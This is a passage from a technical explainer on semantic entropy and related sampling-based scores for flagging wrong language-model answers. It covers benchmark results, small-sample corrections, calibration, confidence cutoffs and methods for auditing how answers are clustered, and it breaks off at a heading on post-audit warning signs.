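Kuhn and colleagues ran the first tests in 2023, on Meta's OPT model with 30 billion parameters. They drew ten answers to each of about 8,000 questions per dataset. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for the number of clusters. The number of clusters is a cruder score because it doesn't distinguish a 9–1 split from a 5–5 split.

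In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets, 30 combinations in all. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the raw wording, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. These tests measured how well the score predicted whether a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, was correct. That answer should usually match the largest cluster, but developers whose program returns the cluster's representative should test how well the score predicts whether the representative is correct.

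All those models are now old. More recent tests use newer but small ones, and their results vary much more. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports these AUROCs for semantic entropy:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ (life sciences) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

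A simpler score, based only on the model's probability for its own answer, reached just 0.664 for Llama on TriviaQA. On MedicalQA it reached 0.690, matching semantic entropy while needing no extra samples.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested compressed versions of two small models on 200 TriviaQA questions each. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy scored 0.691, and a low-compute baseline that compares word sequences scored 0.836. For Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy scored higher than the baseline, at 0.892 to 0.873. Two studies of Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA have therefore reported scores of 0.884 and 0.691 for semantic entropy. The compression, the prompts or the clustering may explain the gap, but chance could account for much of it, since the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.499 to 0.859.

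*BEACON* (2026) reports an even lower figure, 0.595, on its own benchmark, compared with 0.825 for a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features. The paper promotes the combined detector, so there was little reason to optimise entropy alone. Even so, the figure of about 0.8 from the 2024 paper is a poor predictor of how well entropy will work with a new model and a new kind of question. Testing it on a few hundred labelled questions from the intended use gives a better estimate.

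### What ten samples miss

A small sample makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is. Suppose a model gives each of ten answers with probability 0.1, so the true entropy is 2.303. Because some answers repeat, ten samples contain only about 6.5 distinct answers on average, and the discrete entropy averages 1.77. With K possible meanings and n samples, the discrete entropy is too low by roughly (K − 1)/(2n), so the error is larger for questions with more possible answers.

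McCabe and colleagues treated the weighted entropy of 100 samples as the truth and found that the discrete entropy of ten samples was lower on average. They also show that when the probabilities of the meanings are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ten samples will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. It starts with f₁, the number of clusters that contain only one sample. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − f₁/n, and the estimated number of meanings is

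k·n/(n − f₁)

In the river example, only the Elbe cluster has a single sample, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimate is 3 × 10/9 = 3.33 meanings. A coverage of 0.9 means there is about a 10% chance that the next sample names a river that hasn't come up yet.

The Chao–Shen estimator, also from ecology, uses the coverage to correct the entropy. It works in three steps:

1. Multiply each cluster's share by the coverage. The river shares become 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09.
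2. Compute −p ln p for each, which gives 0.359, 0.368 and 0.217.
3. Divide each term by 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a meaning with that share occurs at least once in n samples. These chances are 0.997, 0.988 and 0.611.

The corrected result is 0.360 + 0.372 + 0.355 = 1.087, up from 0.943. Most of the increase comes from the Elbe, because the correction gives a rare answer more weight to account for others that didn't occur.

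The Good–Turing estimate changes nothing when no cluster has exactly one sample, and it divides by zero when every cluster does. McCabe and colleagues therefore use the larger of this estimate and one based on the similarities between answers, described below. In the river example, a consistent judge gives 3 for the second estimate, so the corrected entropy is still 1.087. On BioASQ, their hybrid correction cut the mean squared error of the ten-sample entropy from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. The correction can overshoot if a very rare meaning turns up early or a false split creates a cluster of one.

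The shortfall also means a cutoff chosen for ten samples doesn't carry over to five. The entropy of five samples can't exceed 1.61, however many different answers the model might give.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, handle the unseen answers with Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior belief about the probabilities of the meanings, update it with the observed counts, and take the average entropy under the updated belief. This average depends heavily on how many meanings are possible. With a uniform prior, it is 0.94 for the river counts if there are three possible meanings, 1.10 with four and 1.79 with ten. They use a separate set of training questions to estimate which numbers of meanings are plausible.

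Ciosek and colleagues also use the probabilities of the sampled texts, because a meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled wordings combined. Even one sample can therefore be informative: if its text has a probability of 0.97, all other meanings together have at most 0.03. They report that their method needs 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. It can also draw more samples for harder questions, stopping once the estimate is precise enough. The inequality in the paper's stopping rule needs to be reversed, because the pseudocode as written would stop while the variance is still high.

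### Scores built on degrees of similarity

All these estimates start from clusters, so answers in different clusters count as equally different whether they nearly agree or contradict each other. Several newer scores instead use the similarities between answers directly.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed the graph-Laplacian score in 2024. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, software gives every pair of answers a weight equal to the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. It then computes the eigenvalues λᵢ of the normalized Laplacian, a matrix built from these weights, and adds up max(0, 1 − λᵢ). The sum is the number of clusters if all the weights are 0 or 1 and consistent, but it need not be a whole number if some weights are intermediate. For two answers with weight w, the score is 2/(1 + w), which is 1 for full entailment, 2 for none, and 1.33 for a weight of 0.5.

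Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the verdicts "neutral" and "contradiction" as well as "entailment". Each direction of a pair contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The software turns the resulting graph into a matrix that spreads weight along the links (a heat kernel), scales the matrix's eigenvalues to add up to one, and takes their entropy. The table shows the results for ten answers in which every pair gets the same verdict, using the same default setting as McCabe and colleagues.

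| Verdict on every pair | Discrete entropy, strict rule | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Contradiction | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Strict clustering treats ten compatible answers like ten conflicting ones, and the kernel score puts them about halfway down the scale.

Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, from 2025, needs no matrix algebra. For each answer, software sums exp(f/τ) over all the answers, where f is the similarity between the two answers and τ is a scale, and takes the logarithm. The score is minus the average of these logarithms. If river answers have a similarity of 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, with τ = 1, the score is −2.84, compared with −3.30 for unanimous answers and −2.46 for ten different ones. Only the order of the scores matters. McCabe and colleagues computed similarity from shared word sequences, which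 brings back some of the sensitivity to wording that clustering removes.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, combine embedding and entailment similarities, let each answer belong partly to several groups, and measure the spread with Rényi entropy, ln(Σ pᵢᵅ)/(1 − α). Rare meanings count more at lower values of the order α. On the river clusters, order 0 gives 1.099, the logarithm of the number of clusters. Orders close to 1 give the ordinary entropy, 0.943, order 2 gives 0.868, and an infinite order gives 0.693, which is −ln 0.5, where 0.5 is the top-cluster share. The number of clusters and the top-cluster share therefore correspond to the lowest and highest orders. Li and Du apply the formula to the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix instead of cluster shares. They report more stable scores from few samples,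 but their method requires choosing several settings, including the order and the number of groups.

### Which scores rank best

McCabe and colleagues compared how well eleven scores flagged wrong answers, using five models of up to 12 billion parameters and three question sets. They simulated pairwise comparisons between the scores, based on each score's AUROC and its uncertainty, and used the results to estimate a range of plausible ranks for each score.

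| Score | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|
| Graph-Laplacian score | 1–3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid estimate of the number of meanings | 1–4 |
| Entropy over the raw wording | 3–4 |
| Discrete entropy with the hybrid correction | 4–5 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | 6 |
| Number of clusters, Good–Turing estimate, discrete entropy, Chao–Shen entropy, weighted semantic entropy | 7–11 |

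Entropy over the raw wording does better than semantic entropy, the reverse of the 2024 result. A likely reason is that all five scores in the bottom group give the same value to every question whose samples form one cluster, while the six scores above them still vary across those questions. This would also explain why the hybrid correction beats Chao–Shen, since only the hybrid correction can adjust the entropy of a single cluster.

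The ranks don't show how large the differences are. The ranges may also be too narrow, because each of the 15 combinations of model and question set supplied 100 simulated contests. The results still suggest using clusters to choose the answer and a graded score to rank the questions on which the samples agree.

### Does a share of 0.7 mean 70% correct?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every share leaves it unchanged, although the halved shares would make poor probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it rates at 0.7 are correct. Matta and colleagues point out that calibration isn't enough either. A score that always equals the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

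When the Qwen model's answers were sorted into 20 bins by cluster share, the root-mean-square gap between a bin's average share and its fraction of correct answers was 0.251. The gap was much larger, at 0.778, for confidence that the model stated as a number, but an error of 25 points is still too large to treat the share as a probability.

The error can be larger on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when at least 80% of the samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% for a smaller "nano" model. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but the correlation never rose above 0.6.

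One cause is that the share measures how often the model produces an answer, which depends on the sampling settings. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 on a set of forecasting questions. Agreement among the samples fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of clusters rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Accuracy stayed at about 37% until the temperature passed 1.6. Even at a temperature where average agreement equals average accuracy, the shares on individual questions could still be far off.

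Reading confidence from cluster sizes assumes that a model's sampling frequencies equal its degrees of belief. Matta and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and test it with two-step questions. A model should be no more likely to correctly name the river through the capital of Austria than the river through Vienna after being told that Vienna is the capital. On 31% of such pairs, the confidence computed from the samples was higher for the two-step question. Rewording a question also changed the confidence by 0.16 on average.

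Small samples make cluster shares noisy. If seven of ten samples agree, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true share runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. The largest share is also biased upwards, because a cluster is more likely to come out largest if chance has oversampled it. For the model with ten equally likely answers, the true top share is 0.1, but the largest share in ten samples will almost always be 0.2 or more. Across six models, Matta and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from 4 to 16 cut the calibration error from 0.436 to 0.339.

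The practical fix is to collect questions with known answers, sort the program's answers by share, and record how often the answers in each range are correct. If answers with a share of about 0.7 are right 55% of the time, the program should report 55%. The table is valid only for the same model, temperature, number of samples and matching rule, and only for similar questions. A table made from trivia questions would have been badly wrong on GPQA.

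### Declining to answer

Many systems need only a confidence cutoff, above which they answer and below which they decline or pass the question to a person. Farquhar and colleagues measure how well this works with rejection accuracy, the accuracy on the X% of questions with the lowest uncertainty. They average it over all values of X to get the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC).

In the AUROC example, the correct answers had uncertainties of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.6. Answering all five questions gives 60% accuracy. Declining the least certain question raises this to 75%. Declining two lowers it to 67%, because the second one was answered correctly, and declining three raises it to 100%. A stricter cutoff usually raises accuracy, but not at every step, so it is worth plotting the whole curve.

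If the program has calibrated probabilities, the cutoff can be calculated from the scores for right, wrong and declined answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and declining scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.75 if a wrong answer loses three times what a right one gains. Without calibrated probabilities, someone has to try cutoffs on labelled questions and pick one that gives acceptable accuracy. The accuracy estimate is rough unless many questions pass the cutoff. If 90 of 100 accepted answers are right, the standard error is three percentage points.

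Tied entropies limit how finely a cutoff can separate questions. Ten samples can produce at most 42 different entropies, and many questions often have an entropy of exactly zero. If half the questions do, no cutoff on entropy can accept only the safest tenth.

A perfectly placed cutoff can't compensate for weak ranking on a hard task. On MedicalQA, Llama 3.2 3B answered only 22% of the questions correctly, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.688. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, slightly more than half of the model's most confident 10% of answers would be wrong. The title of *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* describes this case well.

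### When the samples agree on a mistake

A model that always gives the same wrong answer produces one cluster with an entropy of zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, while its internal activations still show signs of uncertainty.

Such errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* found that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of the wrong answers that Llama 3 8B gave on SQuAD. The share whose samples all had the same meaning, regardless of wording, must be at least as high. This limits the AUROC. If 60% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the wrong answers with zero entropy tie with those and rank as less uncertain than the other 40%, so the AUROC can't exceed about 0.92, even if entropy ranks every other pair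 correctly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the questions with unanimous samples have wrong answers.

Cluster sizes are the least reliable guide to confidence on questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) drew five samples per question on TruthfulQA and got an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060, but both were close to zero. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92. But they need labelled examples and access to those activations, and Farquhar and colleagues found that such classifiers do worse when the new questions differ from the training questions.

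*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* instead trains the model to vary its answers more, in the hope that it will do so mainly where it is unsure. The training rewards variety itself, so the model may also start to vary answers it knows. Pooling samples from several models, as in voting, needs no such training. Farquhar and colleagues argue that consistent errors have other causes, such as false statements in the training data, and need a separate method.

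### Questions with several right answers

The opposite problem arises when a question has many correct answers. If a model is asked to "Name a continent on Earth" and names each of the seven equally often, it is always right, but the true entropy of its answers is ln 7, or 1.95, and the top share is one seventh. A cutoff chosen on trivia questions would reject these answers. Ilia and Aziz pointed out in 2024 that variation in a model's answers need not mean error, and McCabe and colleagues cite them when they list this as a limitation of all the scores they tested.

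Kernel Language Entropy helps a little if the classifier marks "Asia" and "Africa" as neutral, because the method assigns less uncertainty to compatible answers than to contradictory ones. But the classifier may well label them a contradiction, treating both as descriptions of the same continent.

Changing the question is more reliable. If the user needs only one continent, the program can prompt the model several times with a yes/no question about each candidate, such as "Is Asia a continent?", and use the share of "yes" answers as the confidence in that candidate. "Yes" and "no" can't both be correct, so disagreement among the samples again indicates doubt. The extra sampling is worthwhile mainly for open questions such as "Name a drug that lowers blood pressure", where the program can't tell from the spread of answers whether they differ because many are correct or because the model is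 guessing.

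## Measuring clustering errors and their effects

The vote and the confidence score both come from the cluster sizes, so a judge's mistakes can distort either one. The table starts from the correct clusters in the river example and makes one change at a time.

| Change to the clusters | Sizes | Winner | Top-cluster share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Danube 5, Rhine 4, Elbe 1 | Danube | 0.5 | 0.943 |
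| "Danube River" splits off | Rhine 4, Danube 3, "Danube River" 2, Elbe 1 | Rhine | 0.4 | 1.280 |
| "It is the Danube" moves to the Rhine cluster | Rhine cluster 5, Danube 4, Elbe 1 | Rhine | 0.5 | 0.943 |
| "the Elbe" joins the Rhine cluster | Danube 5, Rhine cluster 5 | Tie | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Danube and Rhine merge | Merged cluster 9, Elbe 1 | Depends on the representative | 0.9 | 0.325 |

Splitting off "Danube River" takes two votes from the Danube, so the Rhine wins by 4 to 3. The entropy also rises, so the program can at least flag the result as uncertain. Merging the Danube and Rhine answers is worse, because the score then indicates high confidence in a cluster that contains two different answers. The user sees "the Rhine" if the program returns the cluster's most frequent wording, and "Danube River" if it returns the member at the centre of the toy embeddings.

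Moving one answer into the wrong cluster creates both a false split and a false merge. Suppose ten answers name three rivers, in clusters of five, four and one. If one answer moves from the largest cluster to the second largest, the sizes are still five, four and one, so the entropy doesn't change, but the largest cluster now names the wrong river. No score based only on cluster sizes can detect this error.

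Dividing a cluster that holds a share p of the samples into fractions r and 1 − r raises the entropy by p × h(r), where h(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r). The Danube cluster has p = 0.5, and "Danube River" is 0.4 of it, so splitting it off raises the entropy by 0.5 × 0.673 = 0.337. A false merge lowers the entropy by p × h(r), where p is now the share of the merged cluster. Merging the Danube and Rhine clusters lowers it by 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618. Merging two large clusters therefore changes the entropy far more than merging two rare answers.

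Whether clustering errors change the vote's outcome depends on the winner's lead. In a 7–2–1 split, the largest cluster can lose four members to false splits and still win. The Danube leads by one vote, so losing one member produces a tie.

### Small error rates and many comparisons

Suppose all ten answers to a question mean the same thing and the judge recognises each match 95% of the time, independently. The greedy pass compares the other nine answers with the first, so it finds a single cluster with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. In another 30% of cases, one answer ends up in its own cluster, which gives an entropy of 0.325. The average entropy is 0.13, although the true value is zero. These errors don't change which meaning wins the vote, because every cluster has the same meaning.

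To keep all the answers in one cluster for 95% of such questions, the judge must recognise 99.4% of matches. A program that acts only when all samples agree is especially sensitive to missed matches. With five samples and a judge that recognises 95% of matches, it would needlessly send a person 19% of the questions whose samples all agree.

False merges have more chances to occur when the answers differ. Ten different answers need 45 comparisons, and a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of comparisons will keep all ten answers separate only 10% of the time. But merging one pair lowers the entropy only from 2.30 to 2.16, which still indicates high uncertainty. False merges do the most harm on questions with two or three large clusters, where one merge can hide most of the disagreement.

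A single wrong verdict can also cause both kinds of error. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) calculates the damage when software asks about pairs in random order and skips any pair whose verdict follows from earlier ones. Take "the Danube", "Danube River" and "the Rhine", and a judge whose only mistake is to match "the Danube" with "the Rhine". The three questions have six possible orders, with these results:

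- In two orders, all three answers end up in one cluster.
- In two, "the Danube" joins "the Rhine", and "Danube River" is left alone.
- In the other two, the software never asks the bad question, because the earlier verdicts already separate the rivers.

On average, one pair is wrongly grouped together and a third of a pair is wrongly separated. In simulations with two clusters of equal size, the average damage grew roughly as cluster size to the power of two thirds, from about 6 pairs for clusters of 16 to about 23 for clusters of 128. These averages include runs in which the software skipped the bad question, so the damage can be much greater when a run goes wrong.

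### Auditing the judge by hand

The arithmetic above needs error rates, and the only reliable way to get them is to have people label pairs of answers. An audit has five steps:

1. Write down the matching rule, with examples of hard cases. Without a rule, two careful people may disagree.
2. Take random questions from real use, then sample and cluster the answers exactly as the program does.
3. Draw two batches of pairs with different wordings. One contains pairs that the software put in the same cluster, and the other contains pairs that it separated. Take only one or two pairs per question, since pairs from the same question tend to share mistakes.
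4. Have two people label each pair as same, different or debatable, without seeing the software's decision.
5. Count the false merges in one batch and the false splits in the other, and note the apparent cause of each.

The causes show what to fix. If refusals cause most of the errors, for example, the program can remove them before clustering.

The results from the two batches have to be weighted by how common each kind of pair is. Suppose the software put 4,000 pairs together and separated 6,000, and the labellers check 200 of each. They find 16 false merges (8%) and 10 false splits (5%), which suggests about 320 false merges and 300 false splits overall. About 3,980 pairs truly match, so the software missed 7.5% of the matches. About 6,020 pairs truly differ, so it merged 5.3% of those. Calculations such as 0.95⁹ should use these last two rates, though strictly they describe the finished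 clusters rather than the judge's verdicts. If the software also stores the judge's verdict on each pair, the same labels show whether the judge or the clustering method made each mistake.

Small audits give imprecise estimates of the error rate. Sixteen errors in 200 pairs are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 13%. Even if the labellers find no errors in 200 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The result also applies only to the settings used in the audit, such as the sampling temperature.

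Artificial pairs are an easy supplement because nobody has to label them. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) built four sets of 1,000 such pairs to test common ways of comparing answers. The table shows the average similarity each method gave.

| Method | Test pairs | Desired similarity | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed | Low | 0.91 |
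| The language model's internal activations | Contradictory answers with the same ending | Low | 0.87 |
| NLI classifier | Two correct answers of very different length | High | 0.29 |
| NLI classifier | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | High | 0.27 |

The embedding methods tended to make false merges, while the classifier tended to make false splits. These pairs are deliberately hard, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary answers. Anyone can build similar pairs from their own samples by changing the key fact in some answers and shortening others.

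### Comparing whole groupings

Pair labels give error rates. A person can also sort all the answers to a question into clusters and compare those clusters with the software's. Three measures of agreement are common. Let T be the number of pairs of answers that both groupings put together, M the number that only the software put together (false merges), and S the number that only the person put together (false splits).

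- Pairwise agreement is the fraction of all pairs on which the two groupings agree, whether they put the pair together or apart.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index is T / √((T + M)(T + S)). It ignores pairs that both groupings separate, and it is 1 for identical groupings that have at least one matching pair.
- Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. The mutual information is I = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢqⱼ)), where pᵢⱼ is the share of answers in the person's cluster i and the software's cluster j, and pᵢ and qⱼ are the shares of those clusters. A common version divides I by the average of the two groupings' entropies. The result is 1 for identical groupings and 0 if the software's clusters reveal nothing about the person's.

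The ten river answers form 45 pairs, of which 16 match. The table applies the measures to several mistakes.

| Software's grouping | False splits | False merges | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Danube River" splits off | 6 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| "It is the Danube" moves to the Rhine cluster | 4 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Danube and Rhine merge | 0 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
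| All ten answers together | 0 | 29 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All ten answers apart | 16 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.58 |

Each measure misses some errors. Mutual information gives 0.58 to a grouping that puts every answer in its own cluster, while the Fowlkes–Mallows index gives 0.60 to one that puts them all together. The index for a single cluster is even higher when one true cluster dominates. If the true clusters have nine answers and one, it is 0.89, although mutual information is still 0. It is therefore worth reporting all three measures and the two error counts. The audit should also record how often the software's winner differs from the person's, because the grouping with the best scores in the table picks the wrong river.

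McCabe and colleagues used these measures to compare clusterings with one person's sorting of answers to questions such as "Name a continent on Earth", a set they call POTATO. The table covers the questions whose answers that person sorted into more than one meaning.

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
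| Entailment judged by a DeBERTa classifier | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings with HDBSCAN, which needs no radius | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

At the best radius, embeddings did about as well as entailment. But as the radius grew from 0.05 to 0.15, mutual information fell from 0.71 to 0.27, while the Fowlkes–Mallows index fell only from 0.86 to 0.79, as expected when a wide radius lumps answers together. The comparison also favors DBSCAN, because its best radius can be found only with the labels used for scoring. Someone without labels could easily choose 0.15, while entailment has no radius to choose.

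McCabe and colleagues give the same measures for questions on which the person found a single meaning, but those figures are harder to trust. A wider radius should only join more answers, so agreement on these questions should rise with the radius, but it falls from 0.80 to 0.76 between the two widest settings. Mutual information is also a poor measure here, since it is zero when the software finds more than one cluster and undefined when it finds one. The false-split rates given earlier for the two entailment judges come from the same part of the results, so they are also less certain.

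### When exact matching is the better choice

Matching by meaning should help most when a model words its answers in many ways, but on short answers the false merges it introduces can outweigh that benefit. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested this with eight open-weight models, as part of a study of when software can safely act on a model's answer. Two of its tasks, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, had free-text answers of a few words. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into Google.

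The main experiments used normalised exact matching, which ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles. Chejarla then repeated the two tasks with bidirectional entailment, using a small DeBERTa classifier whose input included the question. AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points (hundredths of AUROC) for every method that relied on agreement between answers. The table shows the results for semantic entropy.

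| Samples | Exact matching | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from one model | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| 10 from one model | 0.822 | 0.807 |
| 3 from two models | 0.845 | 0.824 |
| 10 from two models | 0.828 | 0.802 |

Pooling ten samples from two models did better than taking ten from one under exact matching but slightly worse under entailment. The entailment result may be worse because the pooled answers contain more distinct names for the classifier to confuse.

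Chejarla also checked 200 randomly chosen pairs out of the 9,812 that the classifier had merged. Of these, 175 were acceptable, such as "yale" and "yale university", 9 were debatable, and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges were pairs of different trivia names, such as "bagpuss" and "casper" or "kiwano" and "kiwi". One person labelled the pairs. The audit covered only merges, so it doesn't measure how many paraphrases the classifier still missed.

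The classifier made the score worse even though most of its merges were right. The wrong merges may fall mainly on questions where the model is guessing, because guesses produce many different names. Merging those guesses makes a wrong answer look reliable. Varied wording may also be a sign of doubt, so even correct merges may discard some evidence. Chejarla didn't test how the wrong merges affected each method, and warns that a larger classifier could cluster differently.

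A different experiment suggests that a better comparison step does improve uncertainty scores. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. They sampled answers to NQ-Open questions from Llama 3.1 8B and had a larger model mark each one as right or wrong. Training moved the embeddings of right answers closer together and those of right and wrong answers further apart. When this encoder replaced the usual comparison in existing uncertainty scores, performance improved in 120 of 126 settings. The best variant had an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest baseline.

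This is good evidence that the comparison step affects detection, but it doesn't show that the encoder's groupings are right. Every training pair contains at least one correct answer, so the encoder is never trained directly on whether two wrong answers agree. It also takes the question as input and is trained on correctness labels, so it may pick up signs that an answer is right. Hoche and colleagues argue that it groups matching answers whether or not they are correct. Checking that would require auditing pairs of wrong answers.

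Swapping one general-purpose judge for another may matter less. In *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote possible readings of 1,660 questions, many of them ambiguous, and then Claude, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B each clustered the same readings. The entropies of the three clusterings detected ambiguous questions with AUROCs within 1.6 points of each other. Changing only the judge while keeping the texts fixed is an easy test to run, but it doesn't replace labels, because different clusters can give similar AUROCs.

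Exact matching is the better default in these cases:

- The answers are option letters, codes, or numbers and dates in a standard form.
- The answers are commands, such as the function calls that Ye and colleagues studied.
- The answers are short names that the model usually writes the same way, and no labelled audit supports a looser rule.

Exact matching's errors are easier to predict because almost all of them are false splits. Normalising text can cause a false merge, such as "US" with "us", but this is rare. Exact matching is a poor choice for full sentences because almost every answer would form its own cluster.

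A program can also combine the two methods by using entailment only for answers that don't match exactly, and merging those answers only if they also share at least one important word. The shared-word requirement would have blocked the merge of "bagpuss" and "casper", but it would also separate "Holland" and "the Netherlands" unless the program has a list of aliases.

### Errors that cancel on average

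An average entropy can look right even when the scores for individual questions are wrong. False splits raise entropy, while small samples lower it by missing rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that makes many false splits could offset the small-sample bias, but they treated the clusters as fixed and didn't test this.

Suppose 80% of questions have unanimous answers and the other 20% have ten equally likely answers. The program draws ten samples per question, and the judge misses 5% of matches but makes no false merges.

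| Type of question | True entropy | Average with ten samples and a perfect judge | Average with ten samples and the 95% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Ten equally likely answers | 2.30 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| All questions | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The overall average is almost exactly right because the two errors nearly cancel, but both errors narrow the gap between the two types of question from 2.30 to 1.66. The cancellation therefore doesn't help a program that ranks questions by entropy.

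Correcting only the small-sample bias can increase the error from false splits. If one of ten unanimous answers is wrongly placed in its own cluster, the uncorrected entropy is 0.33 instead of 0. The Chao–Shen estimator raises it to 0.53 because a lone answer counts as evidence of further unseen meanings. It is better to fix the clustering errors before correcting for sample size.

If the error rates from an audit apply to every pair, simple algebra can use them to estimate the true number of matches from the number the judge reports. In the river example, 16 of 45 pairs match. A judge that recognises 90% of matches and wrongly accepts 5% of other pairs would report 15.85 matches on average. That total is close to correct, although about three of the 45 verdicts would be wrong.

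But real judges confuse some answers more than others. If the judge wrongly matches the Danube with the Rhine 30% of the time and the other rates stay the same, it reports 20.85 matches on average. Applying the uniform 5% rate gives an estimate of 21.9 true matches instead of 16.

Knowing every error rate exactly does not always make it possible to estimate semantic entropy accurately, even with many samples. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with three possible meanings and a judge with known error rates that barely distinguishes them. When the differences between the judge's match probabilities shrink like n^(−0.7) as the number of samples n grows, the best estimate of the entropy still converges to the true value if the judge has one sensitivity and one false-match rate. No estimate converges for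 the judges in the paper whose false-match rates depend on the pair of meanings.

Real judges are far better than this, since n^(−0.7) is less than one percentage point at 1,000 samples. The theorem therefore doesn't show that corrections fail in practice, but it does show that assuming uniform errors can make the problem look easier than it is.

### Setting the cutoff on held-out labels

A judge that returns a score needs a cutoff for counting two answers as the same. The cutoff can be chosen on some of the labelled pairs and checked on the rest. The pairs should be split by question, because pairs from the same question share answers and would leak information between the two sets.

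Suppose the error rates measured on the tuning half are those in the second and third columns below. The last two columns show the results these rates would produce in a greedy pass over ten answers, assuming independent errors.

| Similarity cutoff | Matches missed | Different answers merged | Unanimous question stays in one cluster | Ten different answers stay apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4% | 12% | 69% | 0.3% |
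| 0.80 | 10% | 4% | 39% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 1% | 8% | 64% |

The best cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the program acts on confident answers unchecked, false merges are the main danger, so it makes sense to set a limit on them and pick the loosest cutoff that stays within it. If a person reviews every answer anyway, false splits may be worse, because they waste the reviewer's time. If every cutoff gives too many false merges or too many false splits, as in this table, it is better to change the judge or ask the model for shorter answers.

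The held-out half then gives a fair estimate of both error rates at the chosen matching cutoff. It should also be used to measure how often the winner differs from the winner under a person's clusters. The confidence cutoff, below which the program declines to answer, should be set only after these checks. Changing the matching cutoff changes the cluster sizes, so the confidence cutoff then has to be set again.

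### Warning signs after the audit

An audit goes out of date when the model, the prompt, the temperature or the judge changes, or when users start asking different questions. Several checks need no new labels and can run all the time:

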